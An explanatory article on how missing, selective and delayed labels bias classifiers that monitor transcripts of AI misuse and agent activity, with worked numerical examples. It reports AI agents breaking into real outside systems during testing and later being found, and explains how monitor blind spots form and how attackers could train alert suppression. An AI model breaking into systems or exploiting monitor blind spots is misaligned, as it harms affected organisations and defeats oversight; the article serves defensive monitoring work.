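# Missing labels in the training and testing of classifiers for harmful activity

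## What a missing label is, and the measures used for rare harm

A classifier of harmful activity is a program that reads a record of what someone did with an AI system, or of what the system itself did, and estimates whether the activity was harmful. The record, called a *transcript*, may be a chat in which a user asks for help with a phishing email, or the log of an AI agent, a language model that works through a task by itself and operates other software. A classifier that reads transcripts in live use is a *monitor*. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), separate classifiers on a model's inputs and outputs are now standard for frontier models, the most capable current models.

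Developers train a monitor on past transcripts that people have judged harmful or benign. The recorded judgement is the *label*. Whether the transcript really is harmful is its *ground truth*, and the label can be wrong about it. A label is missing when no judgement has been recorded. Most transcripts have no label, because there are far more of them than people have time to read. An unlabelled transcript is still either harmful or benign, and anyone who trains or tests a monitor has to decide how to handle not knowing which.

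### Scores, thresholds and the people who supply labels

A monitor takes in all or part of a transcript and outputs a number. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by which part of the transcript it sees, at which messages it gives a score, and how it computes that score. The paper uses a suspicion score from 1 to 10, averaged over several runs on the same text. The operator picks a threshold, and if the score at any message reaches it, the monitor flags the transcript for human review. A lower threshold catches more harm but also sends more harmless transcripts to the reviewers, so Pramod and colleagues set it according to how many false alarms the reviewers have time for.

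Those reviewers are the main source of labels. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how outside annotators at OpenAI judged samples of user traffic against written definitions, and internal auditors checked some of their work. The team drew part of the sample at random, part from items that the current model scored above a threshold, and part from items with a score near 0.5, where the model was least certain. When the team graded the annotators, it treated the auditor's verdict as ground truth, which is reasonable, although that verdict is also a label and could be wrong.

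Other labels come from outside, as in card fraud. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes a system that raises a small fixed number of alerts each day, which investigators check and label. Transactions without an alert stay unlabeled until a customer complains, and some customers rarely read their statements, as *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) points out. Reports are probably a weaker source of labels for misuse of AI models, because the user who got the harmful help has no reason to report it and the victim may never learn that a model was involved.

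Incident investigations supply a few more labels, often long after the event. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its security test records for runs in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems. SC Media reported six such runs among 141,006, or about four in every 100,000 (*Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*).

### A worked example, and four measures

Suppose an operator has 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 1,000 are harmful. The existing monitor flags 5,000, which is as many as the reviewers can read, and they read all of them. They judge 400 harmful and 4,600 benign. For simplicity, assume they make no mistakes. The other 995,000 transcripts, including 600 harmful ones, have no label.

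| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 400 | 4,600 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged, no label | 600 | 994,400 | 995,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all transcripts that are harmful, here 1,000 out of 1,000,000, or 0.1%. Real rates can be lower. Among sampled user prompts, Markov and colleagues found self-harm content in 0.04% and hateful content with threats in 0.017%, or 400 and 170 cases in a million.

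*Precision* is the share of flagged transcripts that are harmful, 400 out of 5,000, or 8%. *Recall* is the share of harmful transcripts that the monitor flags, 400 out of 1,000, or 40%. The *false positive rate* is the share of benign transcripts that it flags, 4,600 out of 999,000, or about 0.46%. Recall and the false positive rate are conditional probabilities, P(flag | harmful) and P(flag | benign), so neither changes merely because harmful transcripts become more or less common. Precision does change, and the four measures fit together as follows:

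precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the numbers above, the top of the fraction is 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004 and the bottom is 0.0004 + 0.0046 = 0.005, so precision is again 8%. On a test set that is half harmful, the same monitor would have a precision of almost 99% with the same recall and false positive rate. Pramod and colleagues note that misuse is rare in the real world but not in a benchmark built to study it. They therefore avoid the F1 score, a common average of precision and recall, because it changes with the base rate, and instead report recall at a false positive rate below 10%. That limit is loose for live traffic at the scale of the example, where a 10% rate would mean 99,900 false alarms, about twenty times what the reviewers can read.

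Accuracy, the share of all transcripts that the monitor classifies correctly, is close to useless when harm is this rare. The example monitor gets 994,800 of the million right, or 99.48%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they checked annotators against auditors on randomly chosen items. Agreement could be arbitrarily high because nearly all the items were benign and both groups could easily recognize them as benign.

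The operator knows only how the first row of the table splits, from the reviewers' work. The split of the second row is available here only because the example stipulates it. The operator can therefore calculate precision from the review alone. The false positive rate depends very little on the missing labels, since it would be 0.460% if the unlabelled transcripts contained no harmful cases and 0.463% if they contained 6,000. Over that same range, recall falls from 100% to about 6%, so the operator cannot compute this measure, the one that concerns undetected harm, from the record.

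### Four things that a zero can mean

Suppose the operator stores the results in a single column, with a 1 for each of the 400 confirmed cases and a 0 for everything else. The column then holds 999,600 zeros, not all recorded for the same reason.

For 4,600 of these, a reviewer read the transcript and judged it benign. The reviewer's judgement is evidence, though in some fields such evidence is weaker than it looks. Apruzzese, Laskov and Tastemirova (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of labelling in cyberthreat detection, point out that an analyst can't verify a piece of network traffic as legitimate without being sure that the machines at both ends are uncompromised. If an attacker has taken over one of them through an unknown flaw, the "benign" label is wrong.

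The remaining 995,000 zeros are for transcripts that nobody reviewed. Work on medical images shows how easily a missing label can be treated as "benign". CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, has four codes for each condition: positive, negative, uncertain, and blank where the radiologist's report does not mention it. *Learning with Noisy Labels by Adaptive Gradient-Based Outlier Removal* (2023) turns the blanks into zeros, on the assumption that a condition the report does not mention has probably left no sign in the image. That is a fair guess in radiology, since a doctor examined the image and could have mentioned the finding. The same assumption is not justified for an unflagged transcript, because no reviewer has opened it.

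A zero can also stand for a review that ended without a decision. The running example has no such cases, but a real review queue will. For example, a user may ask how to disable a particular alarm system without saying whose it is, and the reviewer may read the whole conversation and still be unable to decide. In malware detection, Apruzzese and colleagues report that automatic scanning services give conflicting results for the same file, and that resolving the conflict takes costly expert work. The original *CheXpert* (2019) paper keeps "uncertain" as a separate value and compares several ways of training with it, including leaving those cases out, replacing them all with 0, and replacing them all with 1. It likens the replacements to zero imputation. In statistics, *imputation* means filling a gap with a guessed value.

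Lastly, the answer may not have arrived yet. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a fraud detection system in which the bank had blocked 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and a large majority within a week to ten days. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) puts the delay for clinical labels at months or years. Incidents with AI agents have had similar delays. Tom's Hardware, in *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, reports that an OpenAI agent first got into an Australian government health statistics portal on 18 June 2026 and that OpenAI became aware of it during a review in August, so a dataset frozen in July would have recorded that run as harmless.

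A case can pass through several of these states. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's July search, which relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, missed a set of them. In August, staff came across that set, scanned it, and found another break-in, from January 2026. Until then, the earliest known incident had dated from April. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass looked for signs of internet access and escalated 9.2 million. Claude reviewed those in a second pass and found no further case of similar severity. The other 472 million or so were screened once, but the model's conduct in them was never judged, so they should not be labelled "judged benign".

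Keeping the meanings of a zero apart takes only two more columns, one for the state of the review and one for its date. Operators who skip this and treat every zero as harmless practise *default-benign imputation*. In the example, this would train the next classifier on 600 harmful transcripts labelled as harmless.

### Rubin's three classes of missing data

Statisticians classify missing data by what caused it to be missing. The scheme goes back to *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976), which worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that made the data go missing. It now has three classes. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) notes that Rubin's paper did not mention one of them, "missing completely at random", and that later writers have used another, "missing at random", in two senses. One sense concerns only the pattern of gaps that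 occurred, while the other concerns every pattern that could have occurred. The definitions below follow the second, more common sense.

Y is the ground truth of a transcript, X is everything else the dataset records about it, and R = 1 if the transcript has a label. The *labelling probability* is the chance that R = 1.

Labels are *missing completely at random* if the chance of review is the same for every transcript: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1). The operator would get this by ignoring the monitor and drawing 5,000 of the million transcripts at random, giving each a 0.5% chance of review. Apart from random variation, the labelled set would have the same make-up as the whole. But the reviewers should expect to find only about 5 harmful transcripts, whereas the same amount of reading yielded 400 when the monitor chose the transcripts.

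Labels are *missing at random* (a confusing name) if the chance that a transcript is labelled may depend on what the dataset records but, given that, does not depend on the truth: P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X). Suppose 200,000 of the transcripts come from new accounts, and the reviewers read a random one in 50 of those and a random one in 800 of the rest, which again makes 5,000. New accounts are heavily over-represented among the labelled transcripts, but the labelled transcripts within each group are a random sample of that group. An analyst can therefore estimate the rate of harm in each group and weight the two estimates by the groups' known sizes to get the overall rate. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives sampling by a known property as a standard example of data missing at random.

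If the chance of a label still depends on Y after accounting for X, the labels are *missing not at random*. This would happen if labels came only from victims who complained. Two transcripts identical in every recorded column would then have different chances of a label if only one of them had hurt somebody. Mohan and Pearl (2018), in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, illustrate the three classes with a school survey in which the same blank can arise in three ways. Some pupils lose the questionnaire by accident, some refuse to give their weight because they are at a rebellious age (the school has their ages on file), and some withhold their weight because they are obese.

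Labels from flag-then-review, as in the running example, can be missing at random or missing not at random, depending on what the dataset records. In the example, a harmful transcript has a 40% chance of being labeled and a benign one about 0.46%, a ratio of nearly 87 to 1. If the dataset leaves out the monitor's scores and nothing else in it stands in for them, whether a transcript has a label depends heavily on whether it is harmful, so the labels are missing not at random. If the dataset includes the scores, the same labels are missing at random, because every transcript above the threshold has a label and none below it does, whether harmful or benign. Mohan and Pearl use their graphs to make the general point that the class depends on whether the causes of missingness are among the recorded variables. An operator who never stored the scores can still recover them by running the old monitor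 again, provided that both the transcripts and that version of the monitor still exist.

In practice, reviewers often choose transcripts for reasons they don't record, such as a tip from a colleague or a hunch about one user. Each such choice can make the labels missing not at random, and the data may not reveal it. Mohan and Pearl describe Rubin's version of the "at random" condition as untestable, which is part of their case for stating the causes of missingness explicitly.

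Storing the scores doesn't solve the operator's problem in the example either. The weighting that worked for new and old accounts needs some labelled transcripts in every group, and transcripts below the threshold have no chance of being labelled. Mohan and Pearl require that every combination of the variables include some observed cases, since otherwise the missing values "can be arbitrary". An analyst can fit a curve to the reviewed scores and extend it downwards, but then the answer for 995,000 transcripts depends on the shape of the curve. Labels that exist only where an earlier decision called for a review are known as *selective labels*. OpenAI's sampling avoided the worst of the problem because part of it was random, so even a transcript with a very low score had some chance of being read.

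## How review decides which cases get a label

Selective labels became a named problem in machine learning through work on bail hearings. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of a judge who decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. If the judge releases the defendant, the court later learns whether he appears. If the judge jails him, he can't fail to appear, so there is no outcome to observe. Anyone who uses old records to predict missed court dates therefore has outcomes only for the people whom judges chose to release, who are not a random sample of the people arrested.

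A monitor's review queue determines which cases get labels, much as judges' release decisions do, but there are two differences. First, judges release the defendants they consider safe, so risky people are under-represented among the known outcomes, whereas an operator reviews the transcripts its monitor flags as dangerous, so harmful ones are heavily over-represented among the labels. Second, the operator can still get the missing labels, because an unflagged transcript is already harmful or benign and a reviewer could open it, while nobody can find out what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

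Courts have the advantage that judges disagree. A lenient judge will release some people whom a strict one would have jailed, and Lakkaraju and colleagues use this variation to compare predictions with human decisions. A monitor with a single fixed threshold provides no such variation, because cases with the same score always get the same decision.

### Training on the reviewed cases only

The operator wants P(harmful | x), the chance that a transcript is harmful given x, where x is everything the classifier sees of the transcript. If the operator takes the obvious approach and drops unlabelled transcripts, the classifier estimates P(harmful | x, reviewed) instead. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) points out this mismatch in models trained only on observed outcomes.

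The two are equal if the labels are missing at random given x. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, argue this for medical tests. A model trained only on tested patients can learn the right probabilities if the recorded data account for who got tested. But they warn that sharp rules, such as testing only patients who show the required symptoms, leave "holes" in the training data. A flagging threshold is an especially sharp rule, and for the cases it excludes from review, the model learns only by extrapolation, as De-Arteaga and colleagues put it.

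In the running example, dropping the unlabelled rows leaves 5,000 transcripts, of which 400, or 8%, are harmful. This is eighty times the base rate in traffic. The old monitor flagged all 4,600 of the benign ones, perhaps because they involved security coursework, crime fiction or worried questions about an overdose. The training set contains none of the ordinary unflagged transcripts, such as requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets, that make up nearly all of the traffic.

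This damages calibration. A classifier is *calibrated* if its scores match the observed frequencies, so that 8% of the transcripts scored at 8% are harmful. The new classifier can be well calibrated on transcripts that the old monitor would have flagged, because it trained on those. It has no training data for other transcripts, and if it defaults to the training average, it will give an ordinary transcript a score of about 8%. The true rate among unflagged transcripts is 600 in 995,000, or 0.06%, so the score would be about 130 times too high. Across all the unflagged transcripts, such scores would predict 79,600 harmful cases instead of 600.

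Rescaling the scores would fix this only if the old monitor had picked at random among the harmful transcripts and at random among the benign ones. If it had picked 40% of the harmful transcripts and 0.46% of the benign ones this way, the new classifier's odds would be too high by a constant factor of 87, and a score of 50% would correspond to a true probability of about 1.1%. But the old monitor picked the transcripts it scored highest, so the harmful cases it found differ from those it missed, and no single factor corrects every score.

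False alarms may rise as well. The new classifier learns whatever separates the 400 harmful transcripts from the 4,600 suspicious but benign ones. Suppose the harmful ones usually name a real company as a target, while the coursework uses invented names. Naming a real company is then a useful sign of harm within the review queue, but relying on it elsewhere would cause false alarms because ordinary business emails also name real companies. If the new classifier wrongly flagged only 0.5% of the 994,400 benign transcripts that the old monitor left alone, it would raise 4,972 false alarms, nearly enough to fill the whole review queue.

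A test on held-out reviewed cases would not reveal any of this. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the problem using data from a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data covered 83,311 referrals, with more than 800 variables each. The outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within 730 days, which the researchers knew only for investigated cases. With the real data, a model trained on those cases also gave fairly low risk scores to reports that workers would confidently have screened out, so there was little sign of a problem. The researchers then altered the labels so that only cases workers were very likely to investigate counted as investigated, and every other case counted as harmless. The model trained on investigated cases now failed on the screened-out ones, and the failure showed up only when the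 test set included them.

They treated the workers' confident rejections as negative labels, reasoning that experts who consistently agree are probably right. An operator can't use that argument for unflagged transcripts, because only the old monitor, not an expert, has rejected them.

Dropping the unlabelled rows is correct in one case, when the operator keeps the old monitor and uses the new classifier only to sort its flags. P(harmful | x, reviewed) is then the right quantity to estimate, and the training data match the cases the classifier will receive. Reviewers will waste less time on false alarms, but recall cannot rise above 40% because the classifier never receives the other 600 harmful transcripts.

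### Two rounds of retraining

An operator who replaces the old monitor with the new one also changes which transcripts get labels next, because reviewers read only what the monitor flags. If the new monitor wrongly flags a business email, a reviewer labels it benign and it goes into the next training set. Nobody reads a harmful transcript that the monitor misses, so the next training set doesn't record the mistake. Retraining therefore tends to reduce false alarms over time, but gives the operator no comparable way to learn about misses.

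Suppose the 1,000 harmful transcripts are 500 cases of phishing and 500 cases of an agent misusing someone's login details. The old monitor is better at detecting phishing, so its 400 confirmed cases include 360 of phishing and only 40 of login misuse. The operator retrains the monitor on the reviewed cases and applies it to another million transcripts with the same mix, then repeats both steps once. Reviewers read 5,000 transcripts each time. The counts for the retrained monitors are invented to show how the process can go.

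| Monitor in use | Phishing confirmed (of 500) | Login misuse confirmed (of 500) | Precision | Login misuse missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 360 | 40 | 8.0% | 460 |
| After one retraining | 420 | 20 | 8.8% | 480 |
| After two retrainings | 440 | 10 | 9.0% | 490 |

Nine in ten of the harmful training examples are phishing, so the first retrained monitor gets better at detecting phishing and ranks similar transcripts higher. The queue still holds only 5,000 transcripts, so some login misuse cases that used to enter it no longer do, and the second retraining has even fewer of them to learn from. Precision rises, which looks like progress to the operator, and overall recall also rises from 40% to 45%. But login misuse falls from 10% of confirmed harm to about 2%, so it seems to be disappearing even though it is half of all harm throughout. If the two kinds of misuse share enough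 wording, however, training on phishing may help the monitor find login misuse too.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, used a simple model to prove how far such a loop can go. The model has a city with two areas, one police officer, and an urn of balls in two colours, one for each area. Each day a ball is drawn at random and put back, and the officer goes to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of that colour is added. If the chance of finding crime is 10% in one area and 11% in the other, then with probability 1 the officer eventually spends nearly every day in the second area. If the chances are equal, the split settles at a random value whose odds depend on the balls in the urn at the start, so it does not show that the two areas are alike.

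Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they reach the data wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues derive the share of visits that the quieter area ends up with:

x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √( ((1 + κ)/2)² − λ*κ )

Here λ* is the area's true share of crime, and κ is a ratio. Its numerator is the weight of reported crime times the sum of the two crime rates, and its denominator is the weight of discovered crime times the difference between the rates. With rates of 10% and 11%, the quieter area has 47.6% of the crime. Under this formula, it gets 46.4% of the visits if reports carry half the weight in the data, 37.6% if they carry a tenth, and 9.0% if they carry a hundredth. Even a modest flow of independent reports therefore brings the area's share of visits much closer to its share of crime, but misuse of AI models probably produces few such reports, for the reasons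 given in the first section.

The urn model is crude because it stores only counts, while a monitor classifies text and can generalise from one kind of misuse to another. But the model also understates one problem with a real review queue. The officer in the model always has some chance of visiting the quieter area, whereas transcripts below the threshold are never reviewed.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study retraining with a hard threshold, using loans as their example. A lender accepts applicants whose model score reaches the threshold, learns whether they repay, and trains the next model on them. They prove that a single round of retraining can take the model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows. In their proof, every applicant would repay. Nine in ten have x = −1, one in ten has x = 1, and the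 model estimates the chance of repayment as σ(θx), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and θ can be anything from 0 to some limit B. Training on everyone gives θ = 0, so each applicant gets a 50% chance. Any model with a positive θ accepts only the applicants with x = 1, all of whom repay, so training on the accepted applicants pushes θ up to B. If B is large, the retrained model gives the other nine-tenths almost no chance of repayment, and because they are all rejected, the lender never learns that they would repay.

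The example is contrived, because a model with a constant term could have fitted everybody. But it shows that the error has no general limit, and that the loop can go wrong even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model. Keeping old labels may not help much. In a 400-round lending simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues, a method that reused data from earlier rounds did almost exactly as badly as one that trained only on the latest accepted applicants.

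Some computer security teams feed their analysts' verdicts directly back into the rules that raise alerts. If analysts keep marking one sort of alert as false, the system learns to suppress it. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) found no formal, auditable way to do this that prevents the suppression from drifting and attackers from gaining control of the blind spots. For example, an attacker might set off harmless alerts until the team silences them, then launch a real attack that sets off the same kind of alert. A user of an AI model could do the same, starting with a series of chats that look suspicious but are innocent.

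### Information that the reviewers had and the classifier lacks

So far the decision to review has depended only on x, which is also the classifier's input. Lakkaraju and colleagues were mainly worried about a harder case, in which decision-makers act on information that is related to the outcome but never recorded in the data. A judge may notice who came to court to support the defendant. A reviewer may open an ordinary-looking transcript because a bank has called to say the account belongs to a fraud ring.

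Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, show that this can turn a classifier's ranking upside down. They divide positive cases into those that the input reveals and those that it does not. Call the second group hidden harm. For transcripts with the same x, Bayes' rule gives:

odds of hidden harm if reviewed = odds of hidden harm in all traffic × P(reviewed | x, hidden harm) / P(reviewed | x, no hidden harm)

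Suppose that hidden harm is present in 0.1% of dull-looking transcripts and 0.1% of suspicious-looking ones. Tips lead reviewers to half of the dull transcripts with hidden harm, and the reviewers also read 1% of the other dull ones. They read 90% of the suspicious transcripts with hidden harm and 80% of the other suspicious ones. Hidden harm is then present in 4.8% of the reviewed dull transcripts and 0.11% of the reviewed suspicious ones. Suppose also that harm is visible in the text of 0.01% of dull transcripts and 3% of suspicious ones. The total rate of harm in the reviewed set is then about 4.8% for dull transcripts and 3.1% for suspicious ones, so a classifier trained on that set learns to rate dull transcripts as more likely to be harmful. Among the transcripts that nobody reviewed, the true rates are about 0.06% and 3.05%, so the classifier ranks the two groups in the wrong order.

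Schubert and colleagues looked for this effect in models that use electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, to detect acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors confirm the condition by catheterization, which involves passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries. They choose whom to catheterize partly from symptoms and blood tests that aren't inputs to an ECG model. In data from one hospital's emergency department, 2,437 visits led to catheterization within ten days, and 65,854 led to neither catheterization nor a stress test. The researchers trained three ECG models on the catheterized patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.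 The models' AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770 among catheterized patients. Among untested patients, where the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days as the outcome, the AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, which means that patients with higher predicted risk tended to have fewer events.

A second experiment varied what the models learned to predict. The training data came from 13,589 patients in Chongqing who had all had their arteries X-rayed. Models trained on three categories of heart attack scored 0.680 to 0.709 among the first hospital's untested patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. Of the tenth of patients it gave the lowest scores, 34.3% had a cardiac event, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it gave the highest. A model trained on all forms of the syndrome together scored 0.517, close to guessing.

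The hospital results fit the explanation but don't prove it. In the first experiment, both the patients and the outcome changed, and the researchers acknowledge that people have cardiac events for reasons other than a missed diagnosis. The angina model scored only 0.402 for the same events even among catheterized patients, so the move to untested patients doesn't explain all of its reversal. The model may have learned to recognise the absence of a heart attack, since heart attack patients were among its negative examples.

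The simulation is stronger evidence for the mechanism because the researchers set the true labels and kept the outcome the same. The model could not detect 70% of positive cases, and a clinical sign hidden from the model fully guided testing. Under these conditions, a model that estimated risk perfectly among tested patients scored 0.38 among the untested. Neither selective testing nor undetectable cases caused the reversal alone. Weighting the training cases by their probability of being tested left the score unchanged when that probability was estimated only from the model's input. Using the hidden sign as well in the weights raised the score to 0.638, as did training only on the detectable cases.

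The study gives developers of monitors another reason to record how each case was discovered. A "harmful" label may mean that a reviewer saw the harm in the transcript, or that a bank, a victim or the police reported it. Schubert and colleagues advise medical researchers either to predict what the input can reveal or to add the missing information to the input. An operator can make the same choice, but only if the records show which cases were confirmed from the transcript and which from outside reports.

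### Labels that arrive late

Delay also leaves labels missing, mostly for recent transcripts. In the fraud system described earlier, the bank took more than a day to block most compromised cards, so a training set that ended yesterday would lack labels for most of yesterday's fraud. If unlabeled cases count as benign, a classifier can learn that anything new is safe. This harms detection of new attack methods most, because all the examples of them are recent.

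An OpenAI agent got into the Australian health portal in June 2026, but OpenAI didn't discover this until August. Before then, the accurate label for the run would have been "not reviewed". A monitor retrained in July with only "harmful" and "harmless" as labels would have learned from the run as an example of harmless conduct.

Anthropic's break-ins took longer to find. The April run that the company found in July would have had no label, or a 0, for about three months, and the January run that it found in August for about seven. The July search never reached the January run, but someone who assumed that it had covered everything might have made things worse by changing the run's entry from "not reviewed" to "searched, nothing found".

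One common precaution is to wait for labels to mature. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller et al., 2015) describes an earlier evaluation that trained a detector for malicious PDF files on what was known at the time and judged its results later, once the antivirus labels had matured. That works for malware because antivirus companies keep re-examining the same files. It works less well for misuse of AI, where labels may not mature by themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both found their cases by going back and searching for them, and without those searches a longer wait might have changed nothing. Waiting also keeps the newest attacks out of the training data. An operator who stores the date of each label can at least reconstruct what the record contained on any given day and measure how long it took to find the known cases. That measurement will understate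 the delays because it omits cases that have never been found.

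## What a classifier learns when unlabelled cases are recorded as benign

To avoid throwing away 995,000 unlabelled transcripts, an operator can record them all as benign and train on the full million. Statisticians call this *modal imputation* because it fills each gap with the mode, the most common value. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, call this the simplest and most naive assumption one can make about unlabelled cases, but say people often make it because it lets them use standard training methods. It is common in computer security. Elkind, in *Where we're going, we don't need (negative) labels*, recalls that every speaker at a 2023 conference on machine learning in security mentioned in an aside that benign labels were impossible to get, then described an improvised alternative.

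In the running example, the recorded labels are correct for the 400 confirmed cases, the 4,600 transcripts that reviewers cleared and the 994,400 benign transcripts that nobody read. That is 999,400 out of 1,000,000, or 99.94%. But all 600 errors are harmful transcripts recorded as benign, so 60% of the harmful transcripts are mislabelled. Flipping 600 labels at random would mislabel fewer than one harmful transcript on average.

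A spot check would probably miss the problem too. Someone who carefully reviewed 1,000 randomly chosen zeros would find 0.6 wrong labels on average, and would have a slightly better than even chance of finding none.

### Why the scores come out too low

A classifier trained on this record learns how often transcripts that look like x have a 1 next to them. A transcript gets a 1 only if it is harmful and someone also finds it and labels it harmful. The chance of the second step, for a harmful transcript that looks like x, is the *confirmation probability*, c(x). By the ordinary rules of probability:

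P(recorded harmful | x) = c(x) × P(harmful | x) + P(recorded harmful | x, benign) × P(benign | x)

If every confirmed case is truly harmful, no benign transcript ever gets a 1 and the second term is zero. That leaves:

P(recorded harmful | x) = c(x) × P(harmful | x)

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved this for the case where c is the same for all harmful examples. The proof is only a few lines long, but they remark that nobody had published it before, probably because earlier papers had no separate symbol for whether an example was labelled. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) includes a proof that lets c vary with x.

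The premise that confirmed cases are truly harmful is roughly right for malware. In *Android Malware Detection with Weak Ground Truth Data*, DeLoach, Caragea and Ou (2017) compared verdicts from 2015 and 2016 by VirusTotal, a service that runs many antivirus programs on a file. Between the two years, 1,681 apps in their dataset changed from benign to malware, and one changed from malware to benign. The dataset had far more apps from the official store than from malware collections, which explains part of the difference but probably not most of it. Reviewers of transcripts may be less reliable, since whether a request counts as misuse often depends on intent. Any benign transcripts they wrongly confirm as misuse would raise the classifier's scores for similar transcripts.

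Suppose first that c is 0.4 for every harmful transcript, the average in the running example. Take 1,000 transcripts that look alike, of which 900 are harmful. Reviewers confirm 360 of the harmful ones, and the other 640 go into the record as benign, although 540 of those are harmful. The classifier therefore gives these transcripts a score of 0.36, when the true probability of harm is 0.9.

With the usual threshold of 0.5, the monitor would not flag anything, because even a transcript that is certain to be harmful scores only 0.4. But every score is too low by the same factor, so the transcripts are still in the correct order, and the operator can restore the original decisions by lowering the threshold to 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. A transcript scores above 0.2 exactly when its true probability of harm is above 50%.

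Elkan and Noto show the correction on artificial data with 500 positive points and 1,000 negative ones. They trained one classifier on the true labels and another on data in which only 20% of the positives were labelled and all other points counted as negative. They divided the second classifier's outputs by 0.1928, their estimate of c. The two decision boundaries were then close together wherever positive and negative points were both common.

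### When some kinds of harm are easier to confirm

A constant c means that reviewers are equally likely to find any harmful transcript, which is rarely true. For example, two transcripts might each be 60% likely to be harmful. One looks like an ordinary phishing email, and reviewers confirm 80% of harmful transcripts of that kind. In the other, an agent doing legitimate database work seems to be copying customer records to an outside server a few at a time. This kind of misuse is new, and reviewers confirm only 5% of harmful transcripts like it.

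| | Phishing | Slow copying of records |
|---|---|---|
| True probability of harm | 60% | 60% |
| Confirmation probability, c(x) | 80% | 5% |
| Score | 0.48 | 0.03 |
| Score when harm is 50% likely | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| Highest possible score | 0.80 | 0.05 |

No single threshold now flags phishing and slow copying at the same probability of harm. The threshold of 0.2 that worked before flags the phishing transcript but misses the slow-copying one, and would miss it even if it were certain to be harmful. To flag slow copying that has a 50% chance of being harmful, the operator would need a threshold of 0.025, but the monitor would then also flag anything that looked like phishing and had at least a 3.1% chance of being harmful.

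The ranking is wrong as well. A clear case of slow copying scores 0.05, below a phishing-like transcript with a 7% chance of harm. Dividing all the scores by the average c doesn't help. If that average is 0.4, the two earlier transcripts come out at 1.2 and 0.075. The first can't be a probability, and the second is still only an eighth of the correct value.

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) notes that an analyst who knew c(x) for each transcript could get an unbiased classifier by dividing each score by c(x). The same paper explains that the data alone can't solve the problem when c(x) is unknown, because a missing label may mean either that the case is unlikely to be harmful or that harmful cases like it are unlikely to be labelled. A score of 0.03 could come from a 60% chance of harm and a 5% chance that a harmful case is labelled,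 or from 3.75% and 80%. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* says that existing methods either require an estimate of the labelling chance for each case or make overly restrictive assumptions about it.

New kinds of harm tend to have the lowest c(x). The old monitor has no examples of them, the reviewers' written definitions may not cover them, and victims or investigators have had less time to come forward. Subtle harm also tends to have a low c(x), because a reviewer can open the right transcript and still not notice it. Similarly, Bekker and Davis note that diseases with few symptoms are harder to diagnose. Elkind points out that in security, the most capable attackers also take care not to be found.

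Most examples of such harm in the record are then wrongly labelled as benign. According to *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018), each confirmed case with confirmation probability c stands for an expected 1/c harmful cases, of which 1/c − 1 have no label. For each confirmed case in the table, the expected number recorded as benign is 0.25 for phishing and 19 for slow copying. A classifier trained on 19 slow-copying transcripts marked benign for each one marked harmful may well treat the one marked harmful as noise.

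Default-benign imputation worsens the retraining loop described in the previous section. There, the 460 missed cases of login misuse were absent from the training data. Here, they are included as examples of harmless conduct, and they outnumber the 40 confirmed cases by more than eleven to one. Training on them lowers the scores of such cases further, which also lowers c(x).

Some variation in c is less damaging. Bekker and Davis describe a condition under which the ranking survives, which is that c depends only on the true probability of harm and rises with it. If reviewers confirm 80% of the harmful transcripts among those that are 90% likely to be harmful, and 30% among those that are 60% likely, the scores are 0.72 and 0.18, which exaggerates the gap but keeps the order. The condition holds only if reviewers miss harm solely because it looks doubtful. The slow copying of records breaks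 it, because the copying looks as likely to be harmful as the phishing email but is harder to confirm for other reasons.

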